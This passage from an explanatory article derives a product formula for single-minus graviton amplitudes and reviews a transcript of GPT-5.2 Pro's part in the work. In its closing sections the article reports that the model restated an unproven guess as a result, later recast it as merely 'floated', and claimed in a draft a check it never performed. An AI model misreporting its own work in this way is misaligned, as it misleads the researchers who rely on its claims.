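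All arrows go from lower to higher labels, so every entry below the diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. For any number of gravitons, the result is

$$M_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{i=1}^{n-2}\;\sum_{j=i+1}^{n-1}|[ij]| .$$

One can also derive this formula without a determinant. Each graviton below the outlier is linked to one graviton above it. These links can be chosen independently, and they never form a loop because every link leads upwards. Every combination of links is therefore an increasing tree, and every increasing tree arises exactly once. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each combination. The determinant expresses the same counting argument and shows its relation to the Hodges formula, but the closed formula depends on the outlier condition.

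### Soft factors and the shape of the region

Each factor in the product is a soft factor from Weinberg's theorem,

$$S_a=\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq a}|[aj]|,$$

which equals the sum of the positive brackets $[ja]$. If $a$ lies below the average, these are the brackets with the outgoing gravitons above it, and $S_a$ is exactly the $a$-th factor. The formula then reads

$$M_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{a=1}^{n-2}S_a .$$

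In this form the gravitons $1,\dots,n-2$ need no particular order. When two of them swap places in $\tilde z$, the amplitude stays continuous but has a kink. The outlier and the minus graviton also enter this form in the same way, since neither has a factor of its own and both appear in every $S_a$. One would expect formulas related by exchanges of this kind, because the amplitude has full permutation symmetry.

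The soft theorem is now easy to check for any graviton $a$ below the average. As $\omega_a$ goes to zero, the terms $|[ia]|$ in the other factors vanish, so the amplitude becomes $S_a$ times the amplitude without $a$. The outlier cannot become soft if all the outgoing $\tilde z$'s stay fixed, because without its weight the average would drop below the highest $\tilde z$ among the remaining gravitons, and the momenta would leave the region.

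For a given order of the lower gravitons, the amplitude is also a single polynomial in the brackets, with no walls where the expression changes. The general recursion contains step functions that can jump wherever the averages of two groups of gravitons coincide, and many such places lie inside the region. However, most of these step functions belong to $V$, which vanishes, and the rest involve the sign of $[n,A]$, which the outlier condition fixes.

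### Two cases that satisfy the condition

The numerical values below come from applying the preprint's formulas to outgoing gravitons that all have $\omega=1$, so $|[ij]|$ is the distance between $\tilde z_i$ and $\tilde z_j$. These values do not appear in the preprint.

With outgoing gravitons at $0$, $1$ and $5$, the average is 2 and only the graviton at 5 lies above it. The product formula gives

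$$M_{1234}=(1+5)\times4=24,$$

the same value as the general recursion.

Four outgoing gravitons at $0$, $1$, $2$ and $9$ have an average of 3, and the one at 9 is the outlier. The amplitude is

$$M_{12345}=(1+2+9)\times(1+8)\times7=12\times9\times7=756 .$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, $7+14+56+63+112+504$, one for each increasing tree. The other ten spanning trees contribute nothing. The five-graviton example used earlier to test the permutation symmetry, with outgoing gravitons at $0$, $1$, $3$ and $12$, also satisfies the condition, so the product formula gives its amplitude as $16\times13\times9=1{,}872$.

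### A case that does not

Now place the four outgoing gravitons at $0$, $1$, $5$ and $10$. The average is 4, so two gravitons lie above it, and the charges are $-4$, $-3$, $1$ and $6$. The minus graviton still comes in and all the others still go out. The momenta are therefore in the wider decay region, where $M=\bar V$ holds, and the sum over the 16 trees gives the amplitude. Eight trees pass the test at every link:

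| Links of the tree | Product of brackets | Links at graviton 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 20 | two |
| 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | 100 | three |
| 1–4, 2–3, 3–4 | 200 | two |
| 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 | 225 | two |
| 1–2, 2–3, 2–4 | 36 | one |
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 | 45 | one |
| 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 | 360 | one |
| 1–3, 1–4, 2–4 | 450 | one |
| Total | 1,436 | |

The soft factors of the first three gravitons are 16, 13 and 9, and their product, 1,872, is too large. The other version of the product formula, in which each graviton links only to those above it, gives $16\times13\times5=1{,}040$, which is too small. The two versions agree when the outlier condition holds. They differ here because graviton 3 lies above the average, so its bracket with the minus graviton has changed sign and adds 4 to its soft factor.

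The soft factors are the same as for the gravitons at $0$, $1$, $3$ and $12$, where the product was correct. One can get from that point to this one by moving the third graviton up and the fourth down by equal amounts, which keeps the average at 4:

| Outgoing $\tilde z$ | Amplitude (sum over trees) | Product of three soft factors | Product of links upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 12 | 1,872 | 1,872 | 1,872 |
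| 0, 1, 4, 11 | 1,456 | 1,456 | 1,456 |
| 0, 1, 5, 10 | 1,436 | 1,872 | 1,040 |

In the middle row, the third graviton is exactly at the average. The amplitude is continuous there, approaching 1,456 from both sides, but neither product matches it beyond this point.

The last column of the table of trees shows what goes wrong. Graviton 3 now needs one unit of fluid. If it has other links besides the one to graviton 4, enough fluid arrives from gravitons 1 and 2 to supply it and send the rest on to 4, and the tree contributes as before. If it has only one link, the fluid must come in through that link. The link can then lead to graviton 1 or 2 but not to graviton 4, because the fluid would have to run downhill. Making this replacement in the product of links upwards gives

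$$M_{12345}=16\times13\times5+11\times9\times4=1436 .$$

In brackets, this is

$$\big(|[12]|+|[13]|+|[14]|\big)\big(|[23]|+|[24]|\big)|[34]|+\big(|[12]|+|[14]|\big)|[24]|\,|[35]| .$$

The same expression holds at nearby points, as long as the contributions from gravitons 1 and 2 are each larger than the amount required for graviton 3. The product of soft factors is wrong because it multiplies the extra 4 by $16\times13$, which includes trees where graviton 3 has several links. The correct multiplier is $11\times9$, the sum over increasing trees on gravitons 1, 2 and 4 alone.

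### The mirror case and what remains

A formula of the same kind holds if exactly one outgoing graviton lies *below* the average. Reversing the sign of every $\tilde z$ changes the sign of every square bracket. The ratios inside the step functions and the absolute values stay the same, so the amplitude does too. With the lowest graviton labelled 1 and the others numbered upwards, the formula in the transcript published by OpenAI is

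$$M_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{i=2}^{n-1}\;\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}|[ij]| .$$

For outgoing gravitons at $0$, $7$, $8$ and $9$, which mirror the earlier example, it gives $7\times9\times12=756$ again.

With the mirror case included, the product formula covers the whole decay region for four gravitons, apart from its walls. This is because one or two of the three outgoing gravitons always lie above their average. The first gap appears with five gravitons, when two of the four outgoing gravitons lie above the average and two lie below. In general, the number above the average can range from 1 to $n-2$, and the product formulas cover only the cases 1 and $n-2$.

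The natural next case, according to the transcript, has two gravitons above the average. The formula suggested there is a sum over forests (collections of separate trees), with one tree rooted at each of these two gravitons. Further inequalities would have to fix the signs of $[n,A]$, much as the condition on gravitons 1 and 2 does in the example above. This case is not worked out in the transcript, and Guevara and colleagues leave any simplification of the general solution to future work.

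## Deriving the formula from a symmetry of gravity

The product formula also follows, under two assumptions, from a symmetry of gravity. This second derivation starts from the three-graviton amplitude and adds one graviton at a time, without summing Feynman diagrams. The gluon paper has no comparable derivation. Guevara and colleagues used Weinberg's soft theorem there only to check their answer. They expected the symmetry to act on their results but left that for later work. The March paper presents the symmetry derivation before the one from the recursion, but OpenAI reports that the link to the symmetry emerged only in further exchanges with GPT-5.2 Pro, after the model had solved the original problem.

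### Soft theorems as symmetries

A soft theorem relates an amplitude that contains a particle of very low energy to the amplitude without that particle. For a plus graviton $s$ and generic momenta, Weinberg's theorem takes the following form in the frame used here:

$$\widetilde M_n\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{i\neq s}\frac{[si]}{\langle si\rangle}\,\widetilde M_{n-1}\qquad(\omega_s\to0).$$

This is the first term of an expansion in powers of $\omega_s$. The next term also depends on the angular momenta of the other particles, and the terms at higher powers give further soft theorems.

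Strominger (2021) explains in *$w_{1+\infty}$ and the Celestial Sphere* that one can always recast a soft theorem as a symmetry with a conservation law. The leading graviton theorem corresponds to "supertranslations", which include the four ordinary translations in space and time. The next theorem corresponds to a family of symmetries that includes rotations and boosts. In 1962, Hermann Bondi, his collaborators and Rainer Sachs found that, far from all matter, gravity has more symmetries than special relativity does. *Topics in Celestial holography* (2026) places their symmetries inside a larger tower.

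The tower arises because performing two symmetry transformations in different orders can reveal a new symmetry. Guevara, Himwich and colleagues worked out how the symmetries from plus-helicity gravitons combine in *Holographic Symmetry Algebras for Gauge Theory and Gravity* (2021). The first three soft theorems generate infinitely many others, which therefore add no further constraints on scattering. Strominger then identified the whole tower, at tree level, with part of $w_{1+\infty}$, an algebra that mathematicians and string theorists already knew.

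### Functions on a plane

The elements of $w_{1+\infty}$ are functions of two variables, $q$ and $p$. Two functions combine through the Poisson bracket, familiar from classical mechanics:

$$\{f,g\}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial q}\frac{\partial g}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial g}{\partial q}\frac{\partial f}{\partial p}.$$

Each function generates a motion of the $(q,p)$ plane that preserves areas. To see the connection with gravitons, assign to every spinor $\tilde\lambda=(\tilde\lambda^1,\tilde\lambda^2)$ the wave $\mathbf T_{\tilde\lambda}=\exp(iq\tilde\lambda^1+ip\tilde\lambda^2)$. Two derivatives give

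$$\{\mathbf T_{\tilde\lambda_1},\mathbf T_{\tilde\lambda_2}\}=[1\,2]\;\mathbf T_{\tilde\lambda_1+\tilde\lambda_2}.$$

So combining two waves produces a factor of their square bracket and adds their spinors. Graviton amplitudes behave the same way when $z_1$ approaches $z_2$ at fixed $\tilde\lambda_1$ and $\tilde\lambda_2$. They approach $[1\,2]/(z_1-z_2)$ times an amplitude in which a single graviton with spinor $\tilde\lambda_1+\tilde\lambda_2$ replaces the pair. *Towards Gravity From a Color Symmetry* (2022) stresses that this limit is universal at tree level because the equivalence principle fixes how strongly gravity couples to each particle.

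The L in $Lw_{1+\infty}$ stands for "loop" because the functions also depend on a third variable, which for gravitons is $z$. *Celestial $w_{1+\infty}$ Symmetries from Twistor Space* (Adamo, Mason and Sharma, 2021) showed that the soft-graviton tower coincides with the algebra that acts on Penrose's classical solutions of self-dual gravity.

### Generating the amplitudes with two minus gravitons

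Knowing a symmetry does not automatically tell one how to compute with it. Guevara, Himwich and Miller (2025), in *Generating Hodges' Graviton MHV Formula with an $Lw_{1+\infty}$ Ward Identity*, turned this one into a recursion. A Ward identity is an equation between amplitudes that a symmetry implies. Theirs adds a plus graviton $s$ to an amplitude that already contains the two minus gravitons:

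$$\widetilde M_{1\cdots n}=\sum_{i\neq s}\frac{[si]}{\langle si\rangle}\,\widetilde M_{\hat s}^{(i)},\qquad \widetilde M_{\hat s}^{(i)}=\widetilde M_{\hat s}\Big|_{\tilde\lambda_i\to\tilde\lambda_i+\tilde\lambda_s}.$$

The hat means that $s$ is absent. In each term, a different graviton $i$ absorbs the spinor of $s$. If $\omega_s$ is small, one can expand the shifted amplitude as

$$\widetilde M_{\hat s}^{(i)}=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac1{k!}\Big(\tilde\lambda_s\cdot\frac{\partial}{\partial\tilde\lambda_i}\Big)^{k}\widetilde M_{\hat s}.$$

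The $k=0$ term is Weinberg's soft theorem and the higher terms give the higher-order soft theorems, so the identity expresses infinitely many soft theorems as one shift. In general, it captures only part of the soft expansion. *Asymptotic Symmetries for Logarithmic Soft Theorems in Gauge Theory and Gravity* (2024) notes that tree-level soft theorems beyond the first two depend on the theory.

The universal part is enough to determine amplitudes with two minus gravitons. The starting point, $\widetilde M_3=1/(\langle12\rangle\langle23\rangle\langle31\rangle)^2$, contains no $\tilde\lambda$, so the first shift has no effect, and the four-graviton amplitude is $\widetilde M_3$ times the sum of $[si]/\langle si\rangle$. The shifts affect the result from five gravitons on. Guevara, Himwich and Miller proved that the recursion reproduces a version of Hodges' determinant for every $n$. They expand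 the determinant into forests, in which the new graviton attaches to $i$ and takes over some, all or none of $i$'s neighbours.

The recursion changes only one spinor per term, whereas BCFW recursion changes at least two to conserve momentum at every step. The 2025 identity does not conserve momentum at every step, because two massless momenta usually add up to a massive one, which no single graviton can carry. It therefore generates only the stripped amplitude, and one has to impose momentum conservation at the end.

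In a footnote, Guevara, Himwich and Miller remarked that one might expect the symmetry to generate the amplitudes of self-dual gravity, except that these vanish at tree level. The March paper shows that they can be nonzero when the momenta are half-collinear. Half-collinear momenta also avoid the problem with momentum conservation. If all the $z$'s coincide, $p_i+p_s$ is again massless, with spinor $\tilde\lambda_i+\tilde\lambda_s$, so each shift preserves the total momentum exactly.

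### The identity for one minus graviton

Guevara and colleagues assume that the same identity applies to single-minus amplitudes. At half-collinear momenta, the denominator $\langle si\rangle$ vanishes and the $i\epsilon$ matters again. With delta functions of total integral $2\pi$, each weight becomes

$$\frac{[si]^2}{p_{si}^2+i\epsilon}=\mathrm{PV}\,\frac{[si]}{z_s-z_i}-\frac i2\,|[si]|\;\delta(z_s-z_i).$$

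The delta function confines $s$ to the half-collinear set, and the factor $-i$ belongs to the power of $i$ in front of the full amplitude. The principal values cancel in the sum over $i$, for a reason that the proof below makes clear. What remains is an identity for the stripped amplitude:

$$M_{1\cdots n}=\frac12\sum_{i\neq s}|[si]|\;M_{\hat s}^{(i)} .$$

To add a plus graviton $s$, one lets each existing graviton $i$ absorb the spinor of $s$ in turn, multiplies each resulting amplitude by $\tfrac{1}{2}|[si]|$, and sums the terms.

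In the soft limit, the shifts disappear and the weights add up to the soft factor $S_s$. The brackets of $s$ with the other gravitons sum to zero, so $S_s$ is also the sum of the positive brackets. At the four-particle point used throughout, with $\omega=1,1,1,-3$ and $\tilde z=0,1,5,2$, graviton 1 has brackets $-1$, $-5$ and $+6$ with the others, so $S_1=6$.

### From three gravitons to four

The derivation starts from the three-graviton amplitude, which the symmetries of special relativity fix. Here the three gravitons are labeled 2, 3 and 4, and graviton 1 is the one to be added. Three spinors that sum to zero have equal brackets up to sign, so one can write this amplitude as $|[23]|$, $|[24]|$ or $|[34]|$.

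If graviton 2 absorbs graviton 1, the three spinors are $\tilde\lambda_1+\tilde\lambda_2$, $\tilde\lambda_3$ and $\tilde\lambda_4$. They still sum to zero, and the pair that has not changed gives the amplitude $M_{234}^{(2)}=|[34]|$. In the same way, $M_{234}^{(3)}=|[24]|$ and $M_{234}^{(4)}=|[23]|$. The identity therefore yields

$$M_{1234}=\tfrac12\Big(|[12]|\,|[34]|+|[13]|\,|[24]|+|[14]|\,|[23]|\Big),$$

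which is the four-graviton amplitude from the recursion, term by term. The agreement extends to all half-collinear momenta, including those with two incoming and two outgoing gravitons, and graviton 1 does not have to be soft.

At the point above, the three products are 9, 15 and 24. The terms with negative brackets, $[12]$ and $[13]$, add up to 24, which equals the term with the positive bracket, $[14]$. Each group alone equals the amplitude, and the factor of one half corrects for counting it twice. The proof for more gravitons relies on this pattern.

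### Five gravitons in numbers

The numerical examples in this and the following parts apply the preprint's formulas to momenta that the preprint does not discuss. Take four outgoing gravitons with $\omega=1$ and $\tilde z=0,1,2,9$, whose amplitude the product formula gives as 756. The minus graviton has $\omega_5=-4$ and $\tilde z_5=3$. Now remove graviton 1, at $\tilde z=0$, and add it back with the Ward identity:

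| Graviton that absorbs 1 | Bracket $[1i]$ | Four-graviton amplitude after the shift | Weight times amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $-1$ | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | $-2$ | 128 | 256 |
| 4 | $-9$ | 40 | 360 |
| 5 (minus) | $+12$ | 63 | 756 |

The total is 1,512, and half of it is 756. Again, the terms with negative brackets together give the full amplitude, and so does the term with the positive bracket.

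When graviton 3 absorbs graviton 1, the result has $\omega=2$ and sits at the average of 0 and 2, which is also graviton 2's position. With a larger $\omega_1$, it would move past graviton 2, and the sign of $[23]$ would change. For $\omega_1=2$, the true amplitude is 1,512, but the identity gives 1,578. Guevara and colleagues therefore apply the identity only when $\omega_s$ is much smaller than the other weights, where no shift crosses a wall.

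### The telescoping proof

For general $n$, number the outgoing gravitons as in the product formula, with the outlier last, so that $S_a$ is the sum of $|[aj]|$ over the outgoing gravitons $j>a$. Let $s$ be any graviton below the average. The proof is an induction. Suppose that the product formula holds for one graviton fewer. Removing $s$ deletes the term $|[as]|$ from every $S_a$ with $a<s$ and leaves the later factors alone, so

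$$M_{\hat s}=\prod_{a<s}\big(S_a-|[as]|\big)\prod_{a>s}S_a .$$

Consider first the gravitons $i$ above $s$ among the outgoing ones, for which $[si]$ is negative. Let $R_i=\sum_{b=i+1}^{n-1}|[sb]|$ be the total weight still to come after $i$, and define

$$T_i=R_i\prod_{a<s}S_a\prod_{s<a\le i}\big(S_a-|[sa]|\big)\prod_{a>i}S_a .$$

When $i$ absorbs $s$, every factor with $a<s$ regains its missing term, the factors between $s$ and $i$ each lose $|[sa]|$, and $S_i$ becomes $S_i+R_i$. Because $|[si]|=R_{i-1}-R_i$, a line of algebra shows that

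$$|[si]|\,M_{\hat s}^{(i)}=T_{i-1}-T_i .$$

The sum over $i$ telescopes to $T_s-T_{n-1}$. Since $T_{n-1}=0$ and $R_s=S_s$, the sum equals $\prod_aS_a$. In the example above, the values of $T$ are 756, 616, 360 and 0, and their successive differences are the 140, 256 and 360 in the table.

The remaining terms have positive brackets and come from the minus graviton and the gravitons below $s$. They telescope in the opposite direction. One can write the three-or-more-graviton amplitude $M_{\hat s}$ without $\tilde\lambda_n$, as above, so the minus graviton absorbs $s$ without changing the expression and contributes $|[sn]|\,M_{\hat s}$. Adding the terms for $i=1,\dots,s-1$ restores the missing pieces of $S_1,\dots,S_{s-1}$ one by one, while the factor in front grows from $|[sn]|$ to

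$$|[sn]|+\sum_{b<s}|[bs]|=S_s .$$

The result is again $\prod_aS_a$. The two groups add up to twice this product, and the factor of one half cancels the two, which completes the induction. If the weights keep their signs, the groups cancel, which removes the principal values.

The proof also shows how the soft factors accumulate. If $s$ is the lowest graviton, the minus graviton supplies the entire group with positive brackets, and therefore

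$$M_{1\cdots n}=S_1\,M_{2\cdots n}.$$

A soft factor normally describes only the zero-energy limit. Here, multiplying by it adds a graviton of finite energy, as long as the new graviton goes below all the others and the momenta stay in the region. Repeating this step, starting from three gravitons, builds the whole product.

### What the derivation assumes

The induction proves that the product formula solves the Ward identity. The solution is unique because the identity determines each amplitude from smaller ones, starting from a known seed. But the derivation relies on two assumptions.

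The derivation assumes that the identity holds for single-minus amplitudes. Guevara, Himwich and Miller proved it for two minus gravitons using the known determinant, and that proof does not carry over to an amplitude without such a determinant. The derivation also assumes analyticity. The identity gives the amplitude for small $\omega_s$, and extending it to larger values requires that the amplitude have no wall inside the region. This isn't obvious in advance, because the general formula has many potential walls there.

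The recursion settles both points. It comes from Feynman diagrams and does not use $Lw_{1+\infty}$, but it gives the same product formula, which has no walls inside the region as long as the outgoing gravitons keep their order. The product satisfies the Ward identity, so the identity holds for single-minus amplitudes in this region as long as the shifts cross no walls. The case for the formula therefore rests on the recursion. The symmetry derivation explains why the answer is a product of soft factors, which is not apparent from the sum over trees.

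### Beyond the region

Guevara and colleagues say they do not know whether the symmetry can determine the amplitude outside the region with one outlier. Miller considers it plausible that the symmetry determines every amplitude of self-dual gravity, but this is unproven.

A five-graviton example shows where the difficulty lies. Place gravitons 2, 3 and 4 at $\tilde z=1$, $6$ and $10$ with $\omega=1$, and add graviton 1 at $\tilde z=0$ with a small weight $\omega_1$. Two outgoing gravitons are now above the average, so the outlier condition fails. The Ward identity gives $1105\,\omega_1$, and the sum over spanning trees confirms this value for $\omega_1<1/11$. At $\omega_1=1/11$ the amplitude reaches a wall, beyond which the sum over trees gives

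$$M_{12345}=1051\,\omega_1+594\,\omega_1^2 .$$

At $\omega_1=1$ the amplitude is 1,645, whereas continuing the expression from small $\omega_1$ would give 1,105. In this example the Ward identity works near $\omega_1=0$, but analyticity fails before $\omega_1$ reaches 1. A derivation from symmetry alone would need a rule for crossing the wall. Guevara and colleagues note that the symmetry generators produce additional terms exactly on the walls, which they ignore in their derivation. They leave open whether one can relax the analyticity assumption.

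## What GPT-5.2 Pro was given and what it produced

The main public record of how the graviton result came about is OpenAI's *GR singmin* (2026), a 110-page printout of a ChatGPT conversation, dated 28 February, four days before the preprint appeared. It contains twelve answers from GPT-5.2 Pro, each with the time the model spent thinking. It does not include the symmetry derivation or the reasoning behind the answers, and it does not identify the user who typed the prompts.

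| Answer | Thinking time | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 min 32 s | Summary of the gluon paper's two appendices |
| 2 | 19 min 16 s | Guess: a sum over all spanning trees |
| 3 | 31 min 21 s | Tree solution for generic momenta; the guess restated as a result |
| 4 | 34 min 34 s | General recursion with preamplitudes |
| 5 | 26 min 40 s | Derivation of the difference between the two vertices |
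| 6 | 35 min 26 s | Four and five gravitons; the factor of one half |
| 7 | 30 min 27 s | Decay region; the guess withdrawn |
| 8 | 26 min 38 s | Why the matrix-tree theorem fails |
| 9 | 19 min 50 s | Outlier condition and product formula |
| 10 | 36 min 33 s | First draft of the paper |
| 11 | 17 min 32 s | Second draft |
| 12 | 20 min 14 s | Extra section on amplitudes with two minus gravitons |

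The model produced the product formula after about 4 hours and 15 minutes, and the first draft after 4 hours and 51 minutes of thinking. It spent 5 hours and 29 minutes thinking in total.

### What the user supplied

The user first pasted in the source text of the gluon paper and asked the model to study it, especially the two appendices with the master identity and the derivation of the recursion. The model replied with a summary that gave the master identity in its compact form, with products of step functions, and pointed out two common mistakes, one of them involving a factor of $2\pi$.

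In the second prompt, the user set the task and gave the graviton recursion as a finished formula, with the sum over unordered splits and the squared bracket. The user also replaced the four colour conditions with symmetry under all permutations, stated a leading soft theorem that the amplitude should obey, and wrote that the manipulations would be the same as for gluons. The formula has a leftover equation number, 68.6, so the user probably copied it from other notes or an earlier chat.

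In principle, the recursion already determines every amplitude. The gluon paper supplied the loophole in the textbook proof, the half-collinear momenta, the notation and a sequence of steps to follow. It also stated that the construction generalizes directly to gravitons, which gave good reason to expect an answer. The remaining work was to solve the recursion where all the denominators vanish together and to find a region where the solution becomes short.

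Most of the later prompts are a line or two long, and three of them accept a next step the model had offered. A few others changed the course of the work.

### A guess that passed the wrong test

The model's first answer about gravitons got several things right before any derivation. It expected absolute values to replace the signs in the gluon formulas, and it expected the retarded vertex to vanish in the decay region. It then guessed the amplitude there:

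$$M_{1\cdots n}\overset{?}{=}\sum_{T}\prod_{(i,j)\in T}|[ij]|,$$

where $T$ runs over all spanning trees on all $n$ gravitons, including the minus graviton. The argument for this was that it is the simplest fully symmetric expression with the right soft behaviour. The model labelled it a target to aim for and said that a proof was still missing.

The guess satisfied the soft theorem in the prompt exactly, but that theorem was wrong by a factor of two. A simpler test, the three-graviton case, would have ruled the guess out. All the brackets are then equal in absolute value, so the guess gives $3\,|[12]|^2$, whereas the known amplitude is $|[12]|$. A spanning tree on $n$ points has $n-1$ links, one too many for an amplitude that contains $n-2$ brackets. Neither the user nor the model made this comparison in the conversation.

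In its next answer, the model found the two main parts of the eventual derivation, the formula that splits the squared momentum link by link and the tree sum that solves the recursion for generic momenta. It then presented the earlier guess as the result for the decay region. To reach this result, it kept only the delta function from each propagator and discarded the principal values. This fails when several denominators vanish together, the case that the master identity handles.

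The model then offered to prove that the retarded vertex vanishes in the decay region, but the user asked for the general case first. This correction was important because it returned the model to the gluon paper's sequence of steps. The fourth answer contains the preamplitudes, the general recursion, and the two vertices written as sums over trees.

The recursion in that answer was still flawed because it sorted all $n$ gravitons into groups instead of only the $n-1$ plus gravitons. If a tree includes every graviton, the spinors of the two groups on either side of a link add up to zero, so their bracket $[A_e,B_e]$ is zero and the step functions have no definite value. The model had also copied the difference of the two vertices from the gluon case without calculating it.

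The user's next prompt asked the model to verify that difference explicitly. The calculation in the fifth answer correctly treats the minus graviton separately, and the sixth answer uses the correct set of $n-1$ gravitons without mentioning the change. In the verification, the model's expression lacked a delta function that the master identity requires, and the model dismissed the gap as an overall constant that the gluon paper also glosses over. Momentum conservation supplies the missing delta function, so the result still holds.

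### The factor of one half

In its sixth answer, GPT-5.2 Pro worked out the four- and five-graviton cases and compared them with the soft theorem. For four gravitons, it did the algebra in full and found a factor of one half missing from the prompt. For five, it listed the terms that contribute, skipped the algebra and reported a numerical check without giving the numbers.

The model was right about the factor of one half, but multiplying all the amplitudes by 2, as it suggested, would not remove it. The soft theorem has an amplitude on each side, so the two factors of 2 would cancel. Removing the one half takes a factor that grows with the number of particles, such as $2^n$ for the $n$-graviton amplitude. The user kept the original normalization and later told the model to include the one half in the draft.

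At the end of the same answer, the model still expected the amplitude in the decay region to reduce to a plain sum over spanning trees. It gave this up only in the seventh answer, after showing that the retarded vertex vanishes and that the remaining vertex has a step function on every link. There it described the plain sum as a natural guess it had "floated earlier", although it had presented the sum as a result in the third answer. In correcting itself, the model explained why the step functions matter but did not mention the extra link.

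### Who brought in the matrix-tree theorem

In *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons*, OpenAI says the model solved the problem with a "beautiful and surprising technique", the directed matrix-tree theorem. The transcript shows that the model reached the theorem less directly than this description suggests.

In its second answer, the model introduced the ordinary version of the theorem to write its guess as a determinant. The user had not mentioned trees or determinants. In its third answer, the model correctly applied the theorem to the tree sum for generic momenta, where each link has a fixed weight.

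After the seventh answer, the user asked the model to use the theorem to simplify the result for the decay region. The model replied that this was impossible, because the weight of a link now depended on the rest of the tree. But it added that a determinant could reappear in special subregions where the sign for each link depended on that link alone, and suggested that this might happen in "monotone" configurations.

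The user then asked whether the formula would simplify under further conditions, and gave a particular ordering of the $\tilde z$'s as an example. The model had already mentioned the possibility of a smaller region, and the user decided to pursue it.

The condition depends on how many of the outgoing gravitons lie above the weighted average. An ordering alone would not have been enough, since the gravitons can always be numbered by increasing $\tilde z$. The model found this condition in just under 20 minutes, one of its shorter thinking times. In the same answer, it used the directed theorem to derive the product formula, wrote the formula out for four, five and six gravitons, and added the mirror case.

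The outlier condition is the more important part of this answer because the product follows from it even without a determinant. The model also adapted the matrix-tree theorem, which was already familiar from other graviton amplitudes. It still had to recognize that the new problem needed the directed version of the theorem, which the user's prompts had not mentioned.

### Two drafts

For the tenth answer, the user asked the model to write a graviton version of the gluon paper. The user told it to follow the original as closely as possible, use the region with one outlier, keep the introduction short and print uncertain steps in red. The model returned a complete paper in LaTeX, with a title, an abstract, the recursion, the proofs and two appendices. It copied the five names in the author list from the gluon paper.

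The user then asked for a version that went straight to the region with one outlier and used the five-graviton formula as a motivating example. This second draft leaves out the first draft's section on the whole decay region, which is why the published paper proves the vanishing of the retarded vertex only for the smaller, one-outlier region. In the last prompt, the user asked for a section on amplitudes with two minus gravitons that would introduce the spanning trees and mention Hodges' determinant.

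Much of this text remains in the preprint by Guevara and colleagues. The preprint's sections on the recursion and on the region with one outlier follow the drafts closely, in places almost word for word, and a shortened form of the section on two minus gravitons became an appendix. The first draft described the sum of merging diagrams as a "planar" form factor, a term for colour-ordered gluons. The second draft dropped the word, but the published appendix still uses it, which shows that the appendix derives from the earlier text.

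### What changed before publication

The published paper corrects the helicity prefactor. The model had squared the gluon prefactor, on the grounds that a graviton's polarization is the product of two gluon polarizations. But the delta functions also change when a particle's spinors are rescaled, and they are not squared. With plus gravitons $a$ and minus graviton $n$, the two versions are

$$\text{drafts: }\ \frac{\langle r\,n\rangle^{2(n+1)}}{\prod_{a<n}\langle r\,a\rangle^2},\qquad\qquad \text{published: }\ \frac{\langle r\,n\rangle^{n+3}}{\prod_{a<n}\langle r\,a\rangle^3}.$$

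Rescaling $\lambda_a$ by $t$ and $\tilde\lambda_a$ by $1/t$ must multiply the amplitude by $t^{-4}$. The delta functions supply $t^{-1}$, so the prefactor must supply $t^{-3}$, as it does in the published version. The prefactor in the drafts supplies only $t^{-2}$. This error did not affect the stripped amplitude, because the prefactor equals 1 in the frame used for the calculation. Both drafts printed the incorrect prefactor in black, the color for steps the model labeled as certain.

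The only formula the model marked in red was the subleading soft theorem, which the user had asked for. The first draft also stated in red that this formula had been checked against the recursion, but none of the earlier answers contains such a check. The second draft replaced that claim with a red remark about a complete derivation. The published paper has no separate subleading theorem, but it has the Ward identity from $Lw_{1+\infty}$, whose expansion in the soft graviton's spinor contains a term of the same kind.

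Some of the proofs are shorter in the paper than in the drafts. The drafts wrote out the weighted-variance identity and the argument that a single outlier fixes the signs. Guevara and colleagues mention the identity without displaying it and leave the argument to the reader. They also cite the gluon paper for the master identity, which the drafts had reproduced. The transcript includes these steps in full.

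The published version also contains results that neither draft has. It gives the four-graviton amplitude as half the sum of three products, where the drafts left it as a difference of two vertices. It also gives an explicit solution of the recursion for any number of gravitons and states the permutation symmetry for all $n$ labels. The drafts' formula for this symmetry covers only the plus gravitons, for which the symmetry is automatic.

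The largest additions are the symmetry derivation and the form of the answer as a product of soft factors, neither of which appears in any of the twelve answers. The connection with the symmetry came out of later exchanges, which the transcript does not cover. Guevara co-authored the 2025 paper on the Ward identity, so the physicists already had the main ingredient, but the transcript does not show whether they or the model thought of applying it here.

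### What the transcript leaves out

After the fourth answer, the printout has the note "Branched from Branch · GR FROM SCRATCH". In ChatGPT, branching copies a conversation up to a chosen point and continues it separately. The first four answers therefore came from an earlier chat, whose name suggests that it was also a branch. The printout follows one path through these chats, and the user may have tried and abandoned others. The model may therefore have spent longer on the project than the total of 5 hours and 29 minutes, and there is no way to tell how often the model failed.

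It is also uncertain how much the physicists knew beforehand. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a research roundup for February, notes that they had reported computing graviton amplitudes with the same approach. The wrong factor in the second prompt is weak evidence that the user was not copying from a finished result.

Guevara and colleagues credit both GPT-5.2 Pro and "a new OpenAI internal model" with a significant role at every stage. OpenAI's account of the graviton work and the transcript mention only GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI described what an internal model did for the gluon paper but not for the graviton paper, so it is unknown which system did what.

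Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI and is one of the physicists on the paper, wrote the company's account. He describes the model's work as an extension that would have taken human authors considerable time, and calls its draft excellent. His summary of the input mentions the gluon paper but not the graviton recursion, which the user also supplied. He also leaves out the wrong guess and the prompts that led to the outlier condition, though the account links to the transcript, which includes both.

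According to Lupsasca, most of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing, and much less into generating conjectures. The dates are compatible with this, since the preprints are twenty days apart and the model reached the product formula after a little over four hours of recorded thinking. The remaining time also included the discovery of the symmetry derivation, so it was not all spent on checking. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the hours. The wrong prefactor does show why people who knew the subject needed to check the draft carefully.

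### How others judged the AI's share

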